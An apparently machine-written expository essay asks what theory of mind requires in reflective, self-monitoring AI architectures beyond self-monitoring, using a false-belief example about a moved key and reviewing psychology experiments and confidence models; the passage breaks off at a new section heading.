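# Theory of mind in reflective AI architectures: what it requires beyond self-monitoring

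## What a reflective architecture monitors, and what it leaves out

Theory of mind is the ability to represent what other agents know, believe and want, and to use this to predict or influence what they do. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, in a paper on whether chimpanzees have this ability. Children first show it at around age three to four, according to *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026).

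A reflective AI architecture is a design for an agent that monitors and corrects its own reasoning. Such an agent might notice that it is unsure of an answer and look for more evidence, or that it is repeating the same steps and try another plan. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-monitoring in large language models, describes reading other minds as something like self-monitoring applied to other individuals, but it discusses theory of mind only in its closing list of future directions. Anyone who builds a self-monitoring agent and then puts it among people therefore has to work out how much of the existing machinery can be used to understand other minds and what needs to be added.

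### The object level and the meta-level

Most reflective designs go back to a framework that Nelson and Narens (1990) developed for human memory. They split cognition into two connected levels. The object level does the task, such as reading, remembering, planning or calculating. The meta-level receives information about the object level, which is called monitoring, and sends back corrections, which is called control. Koriat (2007), in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, gives the example of a student preparing for an examination. At the object level, the student reads, relates the material to things already known, fills gaps by inference and tries to memorise. At the same time, the student monitors how this is going and adjusts it. Metacognition consists of this self-monitoring and the control based on it.

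*Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026) describes a system that runs this loop in software, called EDCIM ("Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics"). A language model turns text into mathematical equations, and the system then uses explicit rules to look for signs that the result is wrong. If it finds any, it switches to a more powerful model to make the correction. The system therefore monitors how far it can trust its own output and changes strategy when it detects a likely error.

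The cues have a precision of only 0.488, which means that slightly more than half of the alarms are false, yet the whole system reaches an accuracy of 0.877. A false alarm presumably does little harm beyond an unnecessary call to the stronger model. Conversely, Shakarian cites a theorem that, in some classification problems, even a very accurate error detector may not lead to any correction that raises overall accuracy. A monitor's value therefore depends on what the agent can do with its reports. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) lists monitoring without control as a failure mode in its criteria for evaluating language-model agents. It also calls for a monitor that follows the progress of the whole task, not just single answers.

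Reflective architectures use two levels partly because a model that checks its own output in the same pass tends to favour it. The system in *Knowing When to Critique* (2025) therefore has a separate monitoring agent, which receives the complete draft answer and may question it but may not supply a solution. The flow from the upper level down to the lower one is easier to see in *Meta-R1* (2025), where the meta-level flags suspicious chunks of reasoning, checks them for errors and feeds advice back to the model while it is still generating.

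Shakarian found very little work on control in the fuller sense of deciding where to direct effort. Later work has begun to fill that gap. The agent in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) uses little computation to estimate a task's difficulty, assigns the estimate a confidence value, and expands its effort if the estimate proves too low. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) compares two agents that call the same models and draw on the same budget, and differ only in how they direct the run. One has a dedicated controller, whose judgments ranked candidate answers by correctness better than the confidence of the models that had produced them did.

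The upward flow can carry much more than a confidence score. In *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025) start from a consensus blueprint for human-like minds and give each module a small buffer that reports on the module's state. The buffer might record a failed memory retrieval, the certainty of a result, a feeling that an answer is available although it has not come, or surprise at something in view. In one of their worked examples, an agent playing the word game Wordle retrieves "tripe" from memory, and the buffer marks the word as uncommon. The agent searches its memory of earlier games and finds no particular game with that answer, but it gets a strong signal of familiarity. It infers that a word both uncommon and familiar has probably been an answer before, so it rejects "tripe".

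All of these signals concern the agent itself. Laird and colleagues acknowledge that metacognition in the broad sense covers reasoning about any aspect of cognition, but they limit their proposal to an agent's reasoning about its own. Other agents serve as sources of information about the agent. In another of their examples, an instructor tells a one-armed robot that it needs to do better at putting leftovers in the refrigerator. The robot replays its memory of the job, finds that it kept closing the door and immediately reopening it, and learns to leave the door open while items remain. It learns this about its own habits without needing to represent what the instructor saw or expected.

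Some definitions of metacognition restrict it to self-models. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues, 2025) defines a system as metacognitive if it "exploits self-models in its interaction with itself". It uses this definition to review 36 architectures that keep a memory of their own processing, for purposes such as diagnosing errors and repairing themselves. The definition is reasonable, but an architecture can meet it fully without having a model of anyone else.

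### Lewis and Sarkadi's reflective agent

*Reflective Artificial Intelligence* (Lewis and Sarkadi, 2023) is more ambitious because its design calls for models of other agents at the first stage.

Lewis and Sarkadi begin with the critic agent, a standard design from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. A performance element selects actions. A critic compares the results with a fixed performance standard, a learning element uses the critic's feedback to improve later choices, and a problem generator suggests exploratory actions the agent might learn from. This agent learns, but in their view it does not reflect. Its feedback covers results, and no part of it examines how the agent is reasoning or whether the standard suits the situation.

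Lewis and Sarkadi add a reflective layer on top of the critic agent, based on a model from research on self-adaptive software. The layer contains reflective models, a process that learns them, and a process that reasons with them. It takes in sensor data and higher-level goals such as social norms, and it can act on the critic, on the learning element or directly on the actuators, the parts that carry out actions. Lewis and Sarkadi keep the layers separate mainly because this makes the system easier for designers to understand and analyse. Laird and colleagues instead let ordinary reasoning and metacognition share one working memory.

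The design comes in four tiers, with eight "reflective loops" spread over them.

| Tier | What it adds | What its loops do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models of self and others, and what-if reasoning about proposed actions | Stop an intended action |
| 2 | Learning and updating of the reflective models | Turn experience into concepts; pick up norms and user preferences; take in new goals from an operator |
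| 3 | Several possible ways forward instead of a single best one | Test alternatives; ask "am I stuck?"; ask whether another way of learning would work better |
| 4 | Re-representation of existing models in new forms | Find and reconcile inconsistencies within and between models |

Lewis and Sarkadi call the Tier 1 loop governance. The agent generates an action, and before the actuators carry it out, the reflective layer works through the likely consequences and compares them with the agent's wider goals. It can let the action pass, or block it and call for an alternative. Lewis and Sarkadi liken this to the inner voice that Socrates described, which never proposed an action but could hold him back. One advantage is that when the norms change, only the check has to change, and the agent doesn't have to relearn how it makes decisions. The 2024 journal version of their paper describes a simple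 working example, in which a governor on top of a neural controller moderated the agents' behaviour in a simulated foraging task and made it sustainable. *Think Before You Act* (2026) proposes a similar check for language-model agents, a compliance test that blocks prohibited actions before execution.

Governance depends on models of other people more than the diagram suggests. One failure that motivates Lewis and Sarkadi's work is a voice assistant that suggested a life-threatening activity to a child who had asked for something to do. To catch this, a governor has to predict how a child would interpret the suggestion and what the child would then do, and even an excellent model of the assistant alone isn't enough to predict either.

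So it matters where the models come from, and the paper covers this unevenly. For self-models, Lewis and Sarkadi give concrete examples. A smartphone may hold a parameter that records moisture in its charging port. It may also learn its typical charging behaviour and revise this as the battery degrades. A larger system may discover at run time which resources it has, and an agent may build a simulation of itself in its environment. Lewis and Sarkadi leave the learning algorithm open, but require it to produce a model and update that model as data arrive. In their architecture, information passes from the sensors through reflective learning to concepts, which are then used to create or update self-models.

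None of the eight loops produces a representation of what another agent believes. The closest is the Tier 2 loop that learns norms and user preferences from signs, verbal instructions and observed behaviour, but preferences are not beliefs. In its discussion of learning, the paper says that a future agent could form "more meaningful models of itself and others" if it had some mechanism for representing concepts, but the simulation described alongside is of the agent itself. The paper is most explicit about modelling others under social context, where it notes that agents built on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions can also model the minds of others. It then lists simulating other agents' minds and behaviour among the open research challenges, and mentions Alan Winfield's robots, which predict other agents' actions, as an example to follow. It does not explain how an agent should infer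 what another agent believes from what that agent has seen or done.

This is a little odd, given their opening example. They write that an adult playing chess with a child needs more than skill at chess, including a grasp of the child's current mental model of the game. The paper is a sketch, and they also call self-modelling in complex environments very difficult to implement. But they give examples of self-models, conditions for them and a route through the diagram, while they do little more than mention models of others.

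### Ann's key

Suppose Ann puts a key in a drawer and leaves the room. While she is away, a robot moves the key to a shelf. Where will Ann look for the key when she comes back?

Ann will look in the drawer. A self-monitoring robot's object level holds the belief that the key is on the shelf ("belief" here means a stored representation that guides action, and does not imply that the robot is conscious). Its meta-level adds that the robot is, say, 98 per cent sure of this, because it put the key there itself a minute ago. If its confidence had been lower, the robot could have gone back to check. But even if this monitoring were perfect, so that the robot's confidence always matched its chance of being right, the robot could not use it to predict where Ann will look.

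More accurate self-monitoring would not help the robot predict where Ann will look. If Ann instead watches through a window as the robot moves the key, she will go to the shelf rather than the drawer. The robot's belief about the key and its confidence in that belief are the same in both versions, so its monitor reports the same thing about the belief, even though the correct predictions differ. The robot's record of the episode may show whether Ann was at the window, but the robot still needs a step that infers "Ann believes the key is in the drawer" from "Ann did not see the move".

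Ann's belief is what psychologists call a false belief, one that another agent holds and the observer knows is untrue. In a false-belief task, the observer hears or watches a story like this and has to say what the mistaken person will do or think. The best-known version, the Sally-Anne test, has much the same plot. The belief has to be false because, if Ann were right about the key, a robot with no notion of her mind could answer correctly by reporting its own belief.

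The sentence "Ann believes the key is in the drawer" is also a metarepresentation, a representation of a representation. So is "I am 98 per cent sure that the key is on the shelf". Theory of mind and self-monitoring both use metarepresentation, and Nolte and colleagues cite a consensus in psychology that metacognition requires representations of one's own mental states. They also show that a metarepresentation need not be about anyone's thinking. If an icon represents an apple, an observer's mental image of the icon is already a metarepresentation. The ability to represent things that themselves represent, which the philosopher Aaron Sloman calls meta-semantic competence, is thus broader than either self-monitoring or theory of mind. In Ann's case, the robot needs to represent a belief that belongs to another agent and that the robot itself takes to be wrong.

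Theory of mind here requires the robot to represent that Ann wants the key and believes it is in the drawer, and to use both to predict that she will open the drawer. A tracker that had logged her walks for a month might make the same prediction because she usually goes there. According to Cuzzolin, a system that extrapolates a person's path from past patterns can predict where the person will go but cannot explain why. If Ann sees through the window that the key has been moved, the tracker still predicts that she will go to the drawer, but a robot that updates its representation of her belief does not.

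Suppose this robot runs under Lewis and Sarkadi's governance loop, with the goal of not wasting people's time, and proposes to go on with its work without telling Ann anything. The loop works as designed either way, but its decision depends on the robot's model of Ann. If the model is only "people fetch things from where they are", the simulated Ann walks to the shelf and the governor approves the plan. If the model includes her false belief, the simulated Ann searches the drawer, and the governor has grounds to block the plan and call for an alternative, such as telling her.

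An agent can, to some extent, correct its picture of a person by monitoring itself. Jisu Kim, Mahimul Islam and Ashok Goel describe a case in *ToM4AI 2026*, the workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). Their agent, SAMI, suggests social contacts to students in an online master's programme at Georgia Tech and has served more than 11,000 users. In their example, a student writes that he is an AI researcher in Atlanta but was born in Seoul, and SAMI records Seoul as his current location. When the student objects, a metacognitive layer, which holds a model of SAMI's own tasks and methods, traces the mistake to the step that extracts facts from the introductory post. It then replaces Seoul with Atlanta and explains the correction.

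Kim, Islam and Goel call this theory-of-mind revision, and it is useful for an agent. But in the example the agent corrects a fact about the student, whereas Ann's case depends on a belief she holds. The correction also starts with a complaint from the student. Ann cannot complain that the robot has overlooked her false belief, because she does not know it is false.

### Three senses of "missing"

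The claim that theory of mind is missing from reflective architectures is hard to assess, partly because researchers do not agree on what would count as having it. Alon and colleagues write of a "ravine" between scientific and engineering understandings of the concept, and Cuzzolin complains that the field began building machine theory of mind before anyone had defined it formally. "Missing" is also ambiguous in three ways.

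Saying that an architecture leaves out theory of mind can mean three things. The design may have no component for it, as with EDCIM and the proposal by Laird and colleagues, and one can establish this by reading the design. The design may instead name the component but provide no working mechanism for it, as with Lewis and Sarkadi's Tier 1. One can check for this by asking what would put a belief into the agent's model of Ann, and what would change that belief when she looks through the window. Or the finished system may not show the behaviour, and wrongly predict that Ann will go to the shelf, which one can only find out by running it.

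A system without a dedicated component may still show the behaviour. Large language models, for example, have no part designed to represent other people's beliefs, but in one 2026 experiment such models tracked what other agents knew better than what they themselves knew. Lewis and Sarkadi allow for this by distinguishing cognitive processes that emerge from a system's complexity from those that a designer builds in explicitly. They took the explicit route, the only one where a component's absence from the diagram is a reason to think the system lacks the ability. Conversely, a robot might have a well-built component for Ann's beliefs and still misjudge them, for instance because its cameras missed her at the window.

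The same ambiguity affects Lewis and Sarkadi's 2023 claim that reflection itself is "utterly missing from current mainstream AI", which they made after looking at the structure of neural networks and several older agent designs. Three years later, Liu and colleagues, who look largely at behaviour, find that language models are not yet capable of robust metacognition but show some signs of it, and can improve with prompting or training. Both findings can be right, since the first is about designs and the second is mostly about what systems do.

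Behaviour is not a simple criterion either. A robot with the single rule "people look where they last put a thing" will predict that Ann looks in the drawer, and pass the test. It will wrongly make the same prediction when she has watched the whole move through the window.

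## Whether the machinery for monitoring oneself can be reused for others

A self-monitoring robot already represents some of its own beliefs and how sure it is of them. If the same machinery could also represent Ann's beliefs, the robot might need little more to have theory of mind. Psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether people use one mental system for both abilities, which they usually call metacognition and mindreading.

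### Three accounts of the human case

The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds that people use the same system to understand their own minds and other people's. *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* (Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, 2020), which he co-wrote, describes his view that people have a single set of concepts, such as belief and desire, and a single brain network that applies them to anyone. On this view, only the inputs differ, because a person judging herself can also draw on her inner speech, bodily feelings and visual imagery. Carruthers thinks the system evolved for understanding other people and that self-awareness came from applying it to oneself.

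Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, also philosophers, think self-knowledge needs much less than this. In *Reading One's Own Mind*, they picture a person's beliefs as representations stored in a "Belief Box". When someone believes that p, a Monitoring Mechanism copies p from the box, puts the copy into the frame "I believe that ___", and places the result back in the box. They call this trivial to implement, and it is for a robot with explicitly stored beliefs, because a line or two of code will turn "the key is on the shelf" into "I believe that the key is on the shelf". But the robot has no access to Ann's box, so it can't use this mechanism to learn what she believes.

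Nichols and Stich argue against a single system for reading one's own mind and other people's. If people worked out their own thoughts only from their behaviour and circumstances, as they do with others, they could hardly sit still and say what they were thinking. Yet people who think aloud while multiplying 36 by 24 give reports that match formal analyses of the problem. And if the system for reading others had direct access to the Belief Box, they argue, it would have nothing left to infer. Carruthers can reply that someone sitting still has plenty of inner speech and imagery to interpret, so a single system need not depend on either behaviour and circumstances alone or direct access to beliefs.

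Nichols and Stich distinguish detecting a mental state from reasoning about it, and they propose that people have a separate mechanism only for detecting their own. To reason about their own states, people use the same theory of mind that they use for others. In one experiment they cite, volunteers tolerated stronger electric shocks after taking a placebo that they were told would cause palpitations. Most denied that this information had affected them. Nichols and Stich attribute such errors to faulty reasoning about causes and hold that detection works normally. Even on their account, a robot that explains its own conduct would share some machinery with one that explains someone else's.

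Alvin Goldman's account, which psychologists often call simulation theory, puts self-knowledge first. A person is aware of her own mental states, imagines being in someone else's position, and projects the resulting states onto that person. Mindreading therefore requires everything that self-awareness requires, plus imagination.

These accounts all concern the ability to represent one's own mental states. The philosopher Joëlle Proust argues that some metacognition works without such representations. A feeling of ease or difficulty can lead an animal to go ahead or hold back, even if the animal never has anything like the thought "I am uncertain". Some artificial monitors plausibly work this way too. When Shakarian's EDCIM system finds a warning sign in its equations, it calls a stronger model, and it doesn't need to represent a belief as a belief to do so. A monitor of this kind could work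 very well and still contain nothing an engineer could reuse for Ann.

### Nicholson and colleagues' experiments

Nicholson and colleagues looked for cases where the accounts make different predictions. They tested autistic children, on the assumption that autism involves reduced mindreading, and adults who were using their mindreading on another task at the same time.

| Account | Autistic children's judgements of their own confidence | Adults' judgements of their own confidence during a mindreading task |
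|---|---|---|
| One system | Less accurate | Less accurate |
| Two systems | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Self first (Goldman's version) | Unaffected | Less accurate |

Goldman expects autistic people to monitor themselves normally because he attributes their difficulty with mindreading to imagination, which self-monitoring does not need. But if metacognition is part of mindreading, a task that occupies mindreading should also occupy metacognition.

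The first experiment compared 25 autistic and 25 non-autistic children and adolescents, with similar IQs and an average age of about 13 in both groups. On each trial, a child saw two patches and picked the one with more pixels or, in another version, the one in the lighter blue. In the explicit task, the child then answered the question "Are you confident?" A "yes" won 30 points if the choice had been right and lost 30 if it had been wrong, while a "no" won or lost only 10. The implicit task had the same payoffs, but the child bet by clicking on one of two shapes, and the experimenters avoided mentioning confidence. Comparative psychologists have used similar gambling tasks to argue that monkeys monitor their own uncertainty.

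The researchers scored the children's self-monitoring with the ratio meta-d′/d′. Here d′ measures how well a child tells the patches apart, and meta-d′ measures, in the same units, how well the child's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Dividing by d′ adjusts the score for how well the child tells the patches apart. A ratio of 1 means that confidence reflects about as much information as the choices did.

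Both groups were equally good at telling the patches apart, with a d′ of about 1. On the explicit task, the autistic group had an average ratio of 0.51, against 1.45 for the comparison group. On the gambling task, the autistic group's ratio was higher, at 1.04 against 0.60, but the difference was not significant. Nicholson and colleagues conclude that people can gamble well without representing their own uncertainty. An easy decision feels pleasant, and people in a pleasant state take more risks. This is close to Proust's account of how feelings guide behaviour, except that Nicholson and colleagues would not call it metacognition.

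The result is statistically fragile. The contrast between the two tasks only just reached significance (p = 0.05), and about a third of that contrast came from the autistic children's higher gambling score.

The assumption about autism is also disputed. The sociologist Damian Milton, for instance, argues that autistic and non-autistic people each have trouble understanding the other. Nicholson and colleagues' own two tests of mindreading gave different results. Autistic participants did much worse than the comparison group at describing animated triangles in terms of beliefs and intentions (46 per cent against 70), but almost as well at matching photographs of eyes to mental states (69 per cent against 73). The evidence on metacognition is mixed too. Katyal and Fleming (2024), in *The future of metacognition research*, cite several studies that found weaker explicit metacognition in autistic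 people, and one that found no link between autistic traits and metacognition in visual tasks.

The second experiment avoids this problem because it involved 160 university students with no history of autism. Each student did either the explicit or the gambling task, and half did so while listening to actors speak short phrases. After a phrase such as "That's not what I was told", they had to choose which of two words, such as "uneasy" or "provoked", fitted the speaker's state of mind. This extra task made no difference to how well the students told the patches apart, and it had no significant effect on their gambling. On the explicit task, however, the average ratio was 1.52 for students without the extra task and 0.02 for those with it.

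Meta-d′ itself fell only from 1.76 to 1.13. The average ratio, which suggests a total collapse, probably exaggerates the effect, since anyone whose d′ is close to zero can have an enormous ratio in either direction.

To check whether any second task would have impaired performance as much, the researchers had two further groups of 31 people do the explicit task while judging whether each speaker was male or female. One group heard the original phrases, and the other heard phrases with the words in reverse order and in a neutral voice, which gave almost no clue to anyone's state of mind. Neither group did significantly worse than people who had no second task. The mindreading group did worse than both, but only slightly worse than the group that heard the original phrases. Nicholson and colleagues accept that choosing between new emotion words each time may simply demand more attention than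 choosing between "male" and "female".

Of the three accounts in the table, only the one-system account predicts both the children's and the adults' results. But Goldman's account also predicts the adults' result, and the children's result might arise because autism affects metacognition and mindreading separately. Nicholson and colleagues also mention a version of the self-first account in which poor self-monitoring causes the difficulty with mindreading. They know of nobody who has defended it, but their experiments cannot rule it out. The evidence does suggest that judging one's own confidence and reading someone else's mind compete for a shared resource, but it is less clear that this resource is a dedicated system for representing mental states.

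### Evidence from the brain and from children

*Metacognition and mentalizing are associated with distinct neural representations of decision uncertainty* (Jiang, Wang and Wan, 2022) reports that largely different brain regions were at work when people judged their own uncertainty and when they judged someone else's. If one system did both jobs, the same regions might be expected to be at work in each. In a scanner, 28 participants judged the direction of moving dots and rated their uncertainty. In another task, they watched a display of someone else's trials and estimated that person's uncertainty from how hard the dots were to judge and how long the person took. The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex tracked participants' uncertainty about their own choices. A neighbouring region, the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, tracked the part of their estimates of the other person's uncertainty that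 difficulty and timing could not explain.

The regions for self-monitoring were still active when people judged others. The anterior cingulate was more active when participants were less sure of their estimate of the other person, so it seems to have been monitoring the mindreading. A robot could likewise use its self-monitor to track how far to trust its model of Ann.

Li, Dai and Jia (2022), in *The difference between metacognition and mindreading*, also found a separation between the two abilities, using near-infrared light to measure blood oxygen near the surface of the brain. Thirty-four students learned word pairs, then predicted how likely they or another person were to remember each one. Predictions about themselves involved the fusiform gyrus more, a region linked to memory retrieval, and predictions about the other person involved the right temporoparietal junction more, a region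 linked to understanding intentions. But the method cannot measure activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, where the two abilities might well overlap. Carruthers could also accept the result as it stands, because his account allows the two kinds of prediction to draw on different inputs. A student can try to retrieve a word to judge whether she will remember it later, but she cannot do that with someone else's memory.

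Differences in input may explain a good deal. In *Comparing self- and hetero-metacognition in the absence of verbal communication*, Vuillaume, Martin and colleagues (2020) had people decide which of two tones was higher and rate their confidence, while a partner watched and guessed the rating. They measured how well each set of ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People's ratings of their own answers scored 0.60. Observers who could hear the tones did practically as well, at 0.59, but observers who could not hear them scored only 0.53. People who watched a silent video of themselves also scored 0.53, so watching themselves rather than someone else didn't help.

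In this experiment, hearing the tones mattered more than being the person who answered. That fits both a common mechanism and simple projection. An observer who finds a pair of tones easy to tell apart can assume that her partner did too, and here she would usually be right because both heard the same thing. Jiang and colleagues had prevented this kind of projection by removing the confusing motion from the display that observers saw, so that watching would not make the observers uncertain themselves. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people reuse their own uncertainty when they can.

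Child development offers another way to separate the accounts, since Goldman's implies that self-knowledge should come first. Symeonidou, Doherty and Ross (2025), in *Thinking about thinking*, tested 52 children three times at intervals of about six months, starting when they were three or four. In the metacognition task, a child chose which of two heavily blurred pictures showed, for example, a duck, and then pointed to a "sure" or "not so sure" face. At the first session, 80 per cent of the children passed this task, 52 per cent passed a test of inhibitory control, and 19 per cent passed the theory of mind tests. Inhibitory control is the ability to hold back a ready response, for example by saying "night" to a picture of the sun. No child in the study passed theory of mind without also passing inhibitory control. Symeonidou and colleagues suggest that reflecting on their own minds gives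 children the idea of a mental state, and that inhibitory control then lets them set their own perspective aside.

A child could count towards the 80 per cent without monitoring anything. Each child's score was the proportion of "sure" answers that were right minus the proportion that were wrong, and any score above zero counted as a pass. At the first session, the children chose the right picture on an average of 6.7 out of 10 trials. A child with that accuracy who pointed to the "sure" face every time would score 0.67 − 0.33 = 0.34 and pass. So the study is weak evidence that metacognition comes first. Katyal and Fleming cite research in which children become able to report their confidence at about the same age as they pass theory of mind tests.

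Half of the theory of mind questions that Symeonidou and colleagues asked children were about the child's own mind. In one task, a child expected sweets in a packet, found pencil shavings, and then had to say what she had thought was inside before it was opened. Children found these questions about as hard as questions about someone else's mind. The difficulty seems to lie in representing any belief that conflicts with what one now knows, even one's own belief from a minute ago. A robot has an advantage here because it can keep a log of its own past beliefs, but it would still have to reconstruct Ann's belief.

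### Confidence as a judgement about an actor

Even if people use separate systems to monitor themselves and others, both systems might perform the same calculation. In *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, Fleming and Daw (2017) give a mathematical model of confidence in which the calculation is the same. They first describe the model for one person judging another, then apply it to a person judging herself.

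Suppose that a pattern of dots moves left or right. Call the true direction d, with −1 for left and +1 for right. An actor receives noisy evidence x about the direction and gives an answer a, which is "right" if x is above zero and "left" otherwise. A second person, the rater, receives her own noisy evidence y and sees the actor's answer. Her confidence z is the probability that this answer is correct:

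z = P(d = a | y, a)

To find it, she uses Bayes' rule:

P(d | y, a) ∝ P(d | y) × ∫ P(a | x) P(x | y, d) dx

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the rater calculates the right-hand side for each direction and scales the two results to add up to 1. The factor P(d | y) is the probability of direction d given her own evidence. The integral accounts for the actor's evidence, x, which she cannot see. It weights each possible value of x by its probability and gives the chance that the actor would have answered as he did. To calculate it, she needs an idea of how noisy the actor's evidence is, how noisy her own is, and how strongly the errors in the two are correlated.

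Suppose the actor and the rater both have noise with a standard deviation of 1, and their errors are independent. The actor answers "right", but the rater's evidence is y = −0.5, which on its own gives a 73 per cent chance that the dots moved left. The actor's answer is also evidence, because an actor with this much noise is correct 84 per cent of the time. Given both pieces of evidence, the rater should be 66 per cent confident that he was correct. If his noise has a standard deviation of 4 instead, he is correct only 60 per cent of the time, and her confidence should be 35 per cent.

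Fleming and Daw propose that people judge their own choices as they would judge another person's, treating the part of the mind that made the choice as the actor. Although people have access to their own evidence, the part that rates confidence may get it late, degraded, or by a different route. If the evidence behind the choice and the evidence behind the confidence rating were always identical, the model would reduce to a simpler one in which confidence in a two-way choice never falls below 50 per cent. An agent like that could never conclude that it had just made a mistake, whereas people often notice their mistakes immediately. The separate monitoring agent in *Knowing When to Critique* makes sense for a similar reason.

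For a programmer, this makes it somewhat less important whether monitoring oneself and monitoring others use one system or two. Two tasks that share a system in a brain may compete for it, but software can run the same function twice, once with the robot's noise level and once with Ann's, and the two runs need not interfere.

The model doesn't solve the problem of Ann's key, though, because it assumes that the actor's evidence is noisy but centred on the truth. Ann's evidence is out of date, which random noise doesn't describe. The robot would have to replace the assumption with a record of what she has seen.

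### Predicting someone by running one's own decisions

Goldman's idea of projection translates fairly directly into a program. To predict Ann, a robot could use its own decision process like this:

1. It sets aside its current beliefs and goals, so that the simulation does not overwrite them.
2. It loads what Ann has perceived in place of what it has perceived itself. She saw the key go into the drawer, and she did not see the move.
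3. It loads her goal, which is to get the key.
4. It runs its normal decision process with the motors disconnected.
5. It labels the result, "go to the drawer", as a prediction about Ann, and restores its own beliefs and goals.

The self-monitor can also run during step 4. If it outputs low confidence because Ann put the key away a month ago, the robot might predict that she will hesitate or look in several places. This reuses the self-monitor to predict another person's behaviour, which would also be useful in games. Bang, Moran and colleagues (2022), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms of confidence in self and others*, point out that a chess player's response to an opponent's mistake may depend on whether the opponent seems to have noticed it.

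In 2018, Roberta Raileanu and colleagues built a learning agent along these lines, using a method they called Self Other-Modeling. The agent's decision network takes the state of a game, the agent's own goal and its guess about the other player's goal. To predict the other player, the agent runs the same network from that player's position, with the two goals swapped. After the other player moves, the agent adjusts its guess about that player's goal until the network would have made the same move.

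Alan Winfield's robots use an internal simulator he calls a consequence engine, which contains models of the robot, its surroundings and the agents nearby. Before acting, the robot simulates each possible action and scores the consequences for everyone. In one experiment, a robot predicted that another robot, which stood in for a human, was about to drive into a hole, and moved to intercept it. When the other agents are robots of the same type, the self-model is an obvious place to start in modelling them, though a consequence engine doesn't have to use it that way.

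Alexei Samsonovich's cognitive architectures store several points of view side by side. Each is a mental state with a label such as "I-Now", "I-Past" or "He-Now" that records whose state it is and when. Because these states share a format, the architecture can apply the same reasoning to all of them. It must also avoid treating the contents of "He-Now" as its own beliefs, a problem known as encapsulation.

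### Where the simulator projects itself

All these methods share a weakness. If the simulator fails to replace some of its own information, goals or abilities, it attributes them to the agent it is simulating. Psychologists call this egocentric projection.

In Ann's case, the problem is that the robot has information she lacks. If it skips step 2, the simulated Ann knows about the move and goes to the shelf. Children seem to make this mistake too. In Symeonidou and colleagues' study, they initially scored below chance on the theory of mind tests, probably because they answered according to what was actually true. Raileanu's agent has a subtler version of the problem. When it swaps the goals, it uses its actual goal instead of the other player's guess about that goal, as if the other player already knew it.

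A system can make similar errors about goals. A tidying robot that sees Ann pick up a cup may predict that she will take it to the dishwasher, because that is what the robot would do, even though she is about to make tea. Raileanu's agent can correct such errors by watching what the other player does, but only if it can represent that player's true goal.

Abilities are the case that Bang and colleagues studied. They asked 21 people to bet on whether a decision about moving dots was correct. Sometimes the decision was the participant's own, and sometimes it came from one of three other players, whose accuracy ranged from little better than chance to almost perfect. Participants saw the dots on every trial but not the other player's answer, and they learned how good each player was from the outcomes of the bets. The researchers then compared three explanations of how people bet on others. People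 might project their own confidence onto the player, go by the player's past record, or combine the difficulty of the dots with an estimate of the player's ability. The combined model fitted best:

P(player correct | x) = Σ P(s | x) × P(player correct | s)

Here x is the participant's own evidence, and the sum runs over every stimulus s that might have been on the screen. The factor P(s | x) comes from the participant's own perception, which the model reuses unchanged. The factor P(player correct | s) depends on how noisy the participant thinks that player's perception is, and the participant revises this estimate whenever the player does better or worse than expected.

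Suppose the participant's noise is 0.1 and a weak player's is 0.4. At a motion strength of 0.2, the participant would be right 98 per cent of the time and the player 69 per cent. At a strength of 0.05, the participant would be right 69 per cent of the time and the player 55 per cent. Projection therefore overestimates the player's accuracy by 29 percentage points on the easier decision and 14 on the harder one, so subtracting a fixed amount from the participant's own confidence would not correct both. People may still do something this crude, and Bang and colleagues say their experiment cannot rule it out.

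They read their results as evidence against both pure projection and the idea that people judge themselves with machinery meant for others. I think the practical lesson is that participants used a good part of their own processing to judge the other player, but needed a separate estimate of that player's ability, based on experience with that player.

Jiang and colleagues' participants got no such experience, because nobody told them how the other person had done. After the researchers controlled for difficulty and timing, the participants' estimates were unrelated to the uncertainty the other person reported. Adjusting a simulation to fit a particular person seems to require feedback about that person.

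Likewise, the robot's confidence about the key doesn't indicate how well its model of Ann fits her. It needs a separate estimate of that fit, which it can only get by comparing its predictions with what she does.

### What each account implies for a designer

A designer who follows Carruthers would build one component that attributes beliefs to agents and treat the robot as one of those agents. The component would get extra inputs, such as logs and confidence signals, when the agent is the robot itself. Katyal and Fleming similarly distinguish people's private cues, such as how easily an answer came, from public ones, such as how long it took. Sharing one component should make the robot's explanations of itself and of Ann improve together, but a fault in it would affect both. The robot might also wrongly infer a belief of its own that it could have looked up.

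Following Goldman, the designer would start from the robot's own decision process and make its information, goals and abilities replaceable with those of the agent being predicted. This suits a fleet of similar robots better than it suits people, because the robots have more in common with each other. The prediction can be no more accurate than the replacements. The approach also assumes that an agent knows itself better than it knows others, which is doubtful for language models because they tracked other agents' knowledge better than their own in the 2026 experiment.

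On Nichols and Stich's account, the robot would read its own beliefs directly and use a separate component to detect Ann's. This seems the most sensible starting point for a robot with explicitly stored beliefs, since it has no reason to infer what it can look up. The designer can still have the robot simulate how Ann's beliefs and desires lead to actions, using the same reasoning it uses for its own. But the self-monitor gives almost no help with detecting Ann's beliefs, so most of the new work is in inferring them from what she has seen and done. A neural network is harder because it may have no Belief Box to copy from. Its designer might have to infer the network's state from the outside, as Fleming and Daw do with the actor.

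## Keeping another agent's beliefs apart from one's own

Once the robot has recorded that Ann believes the key is in the drawer, it holds two incompatible claims about the key, and only one of them should guide its own behaviour. If the robot treats Ann's belief as its own, it will go to the drawer when asked for the key. The opposite error, in which the robot attributes its own belief to Ann, is egocentric projection.

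### The man with fairies in his garden

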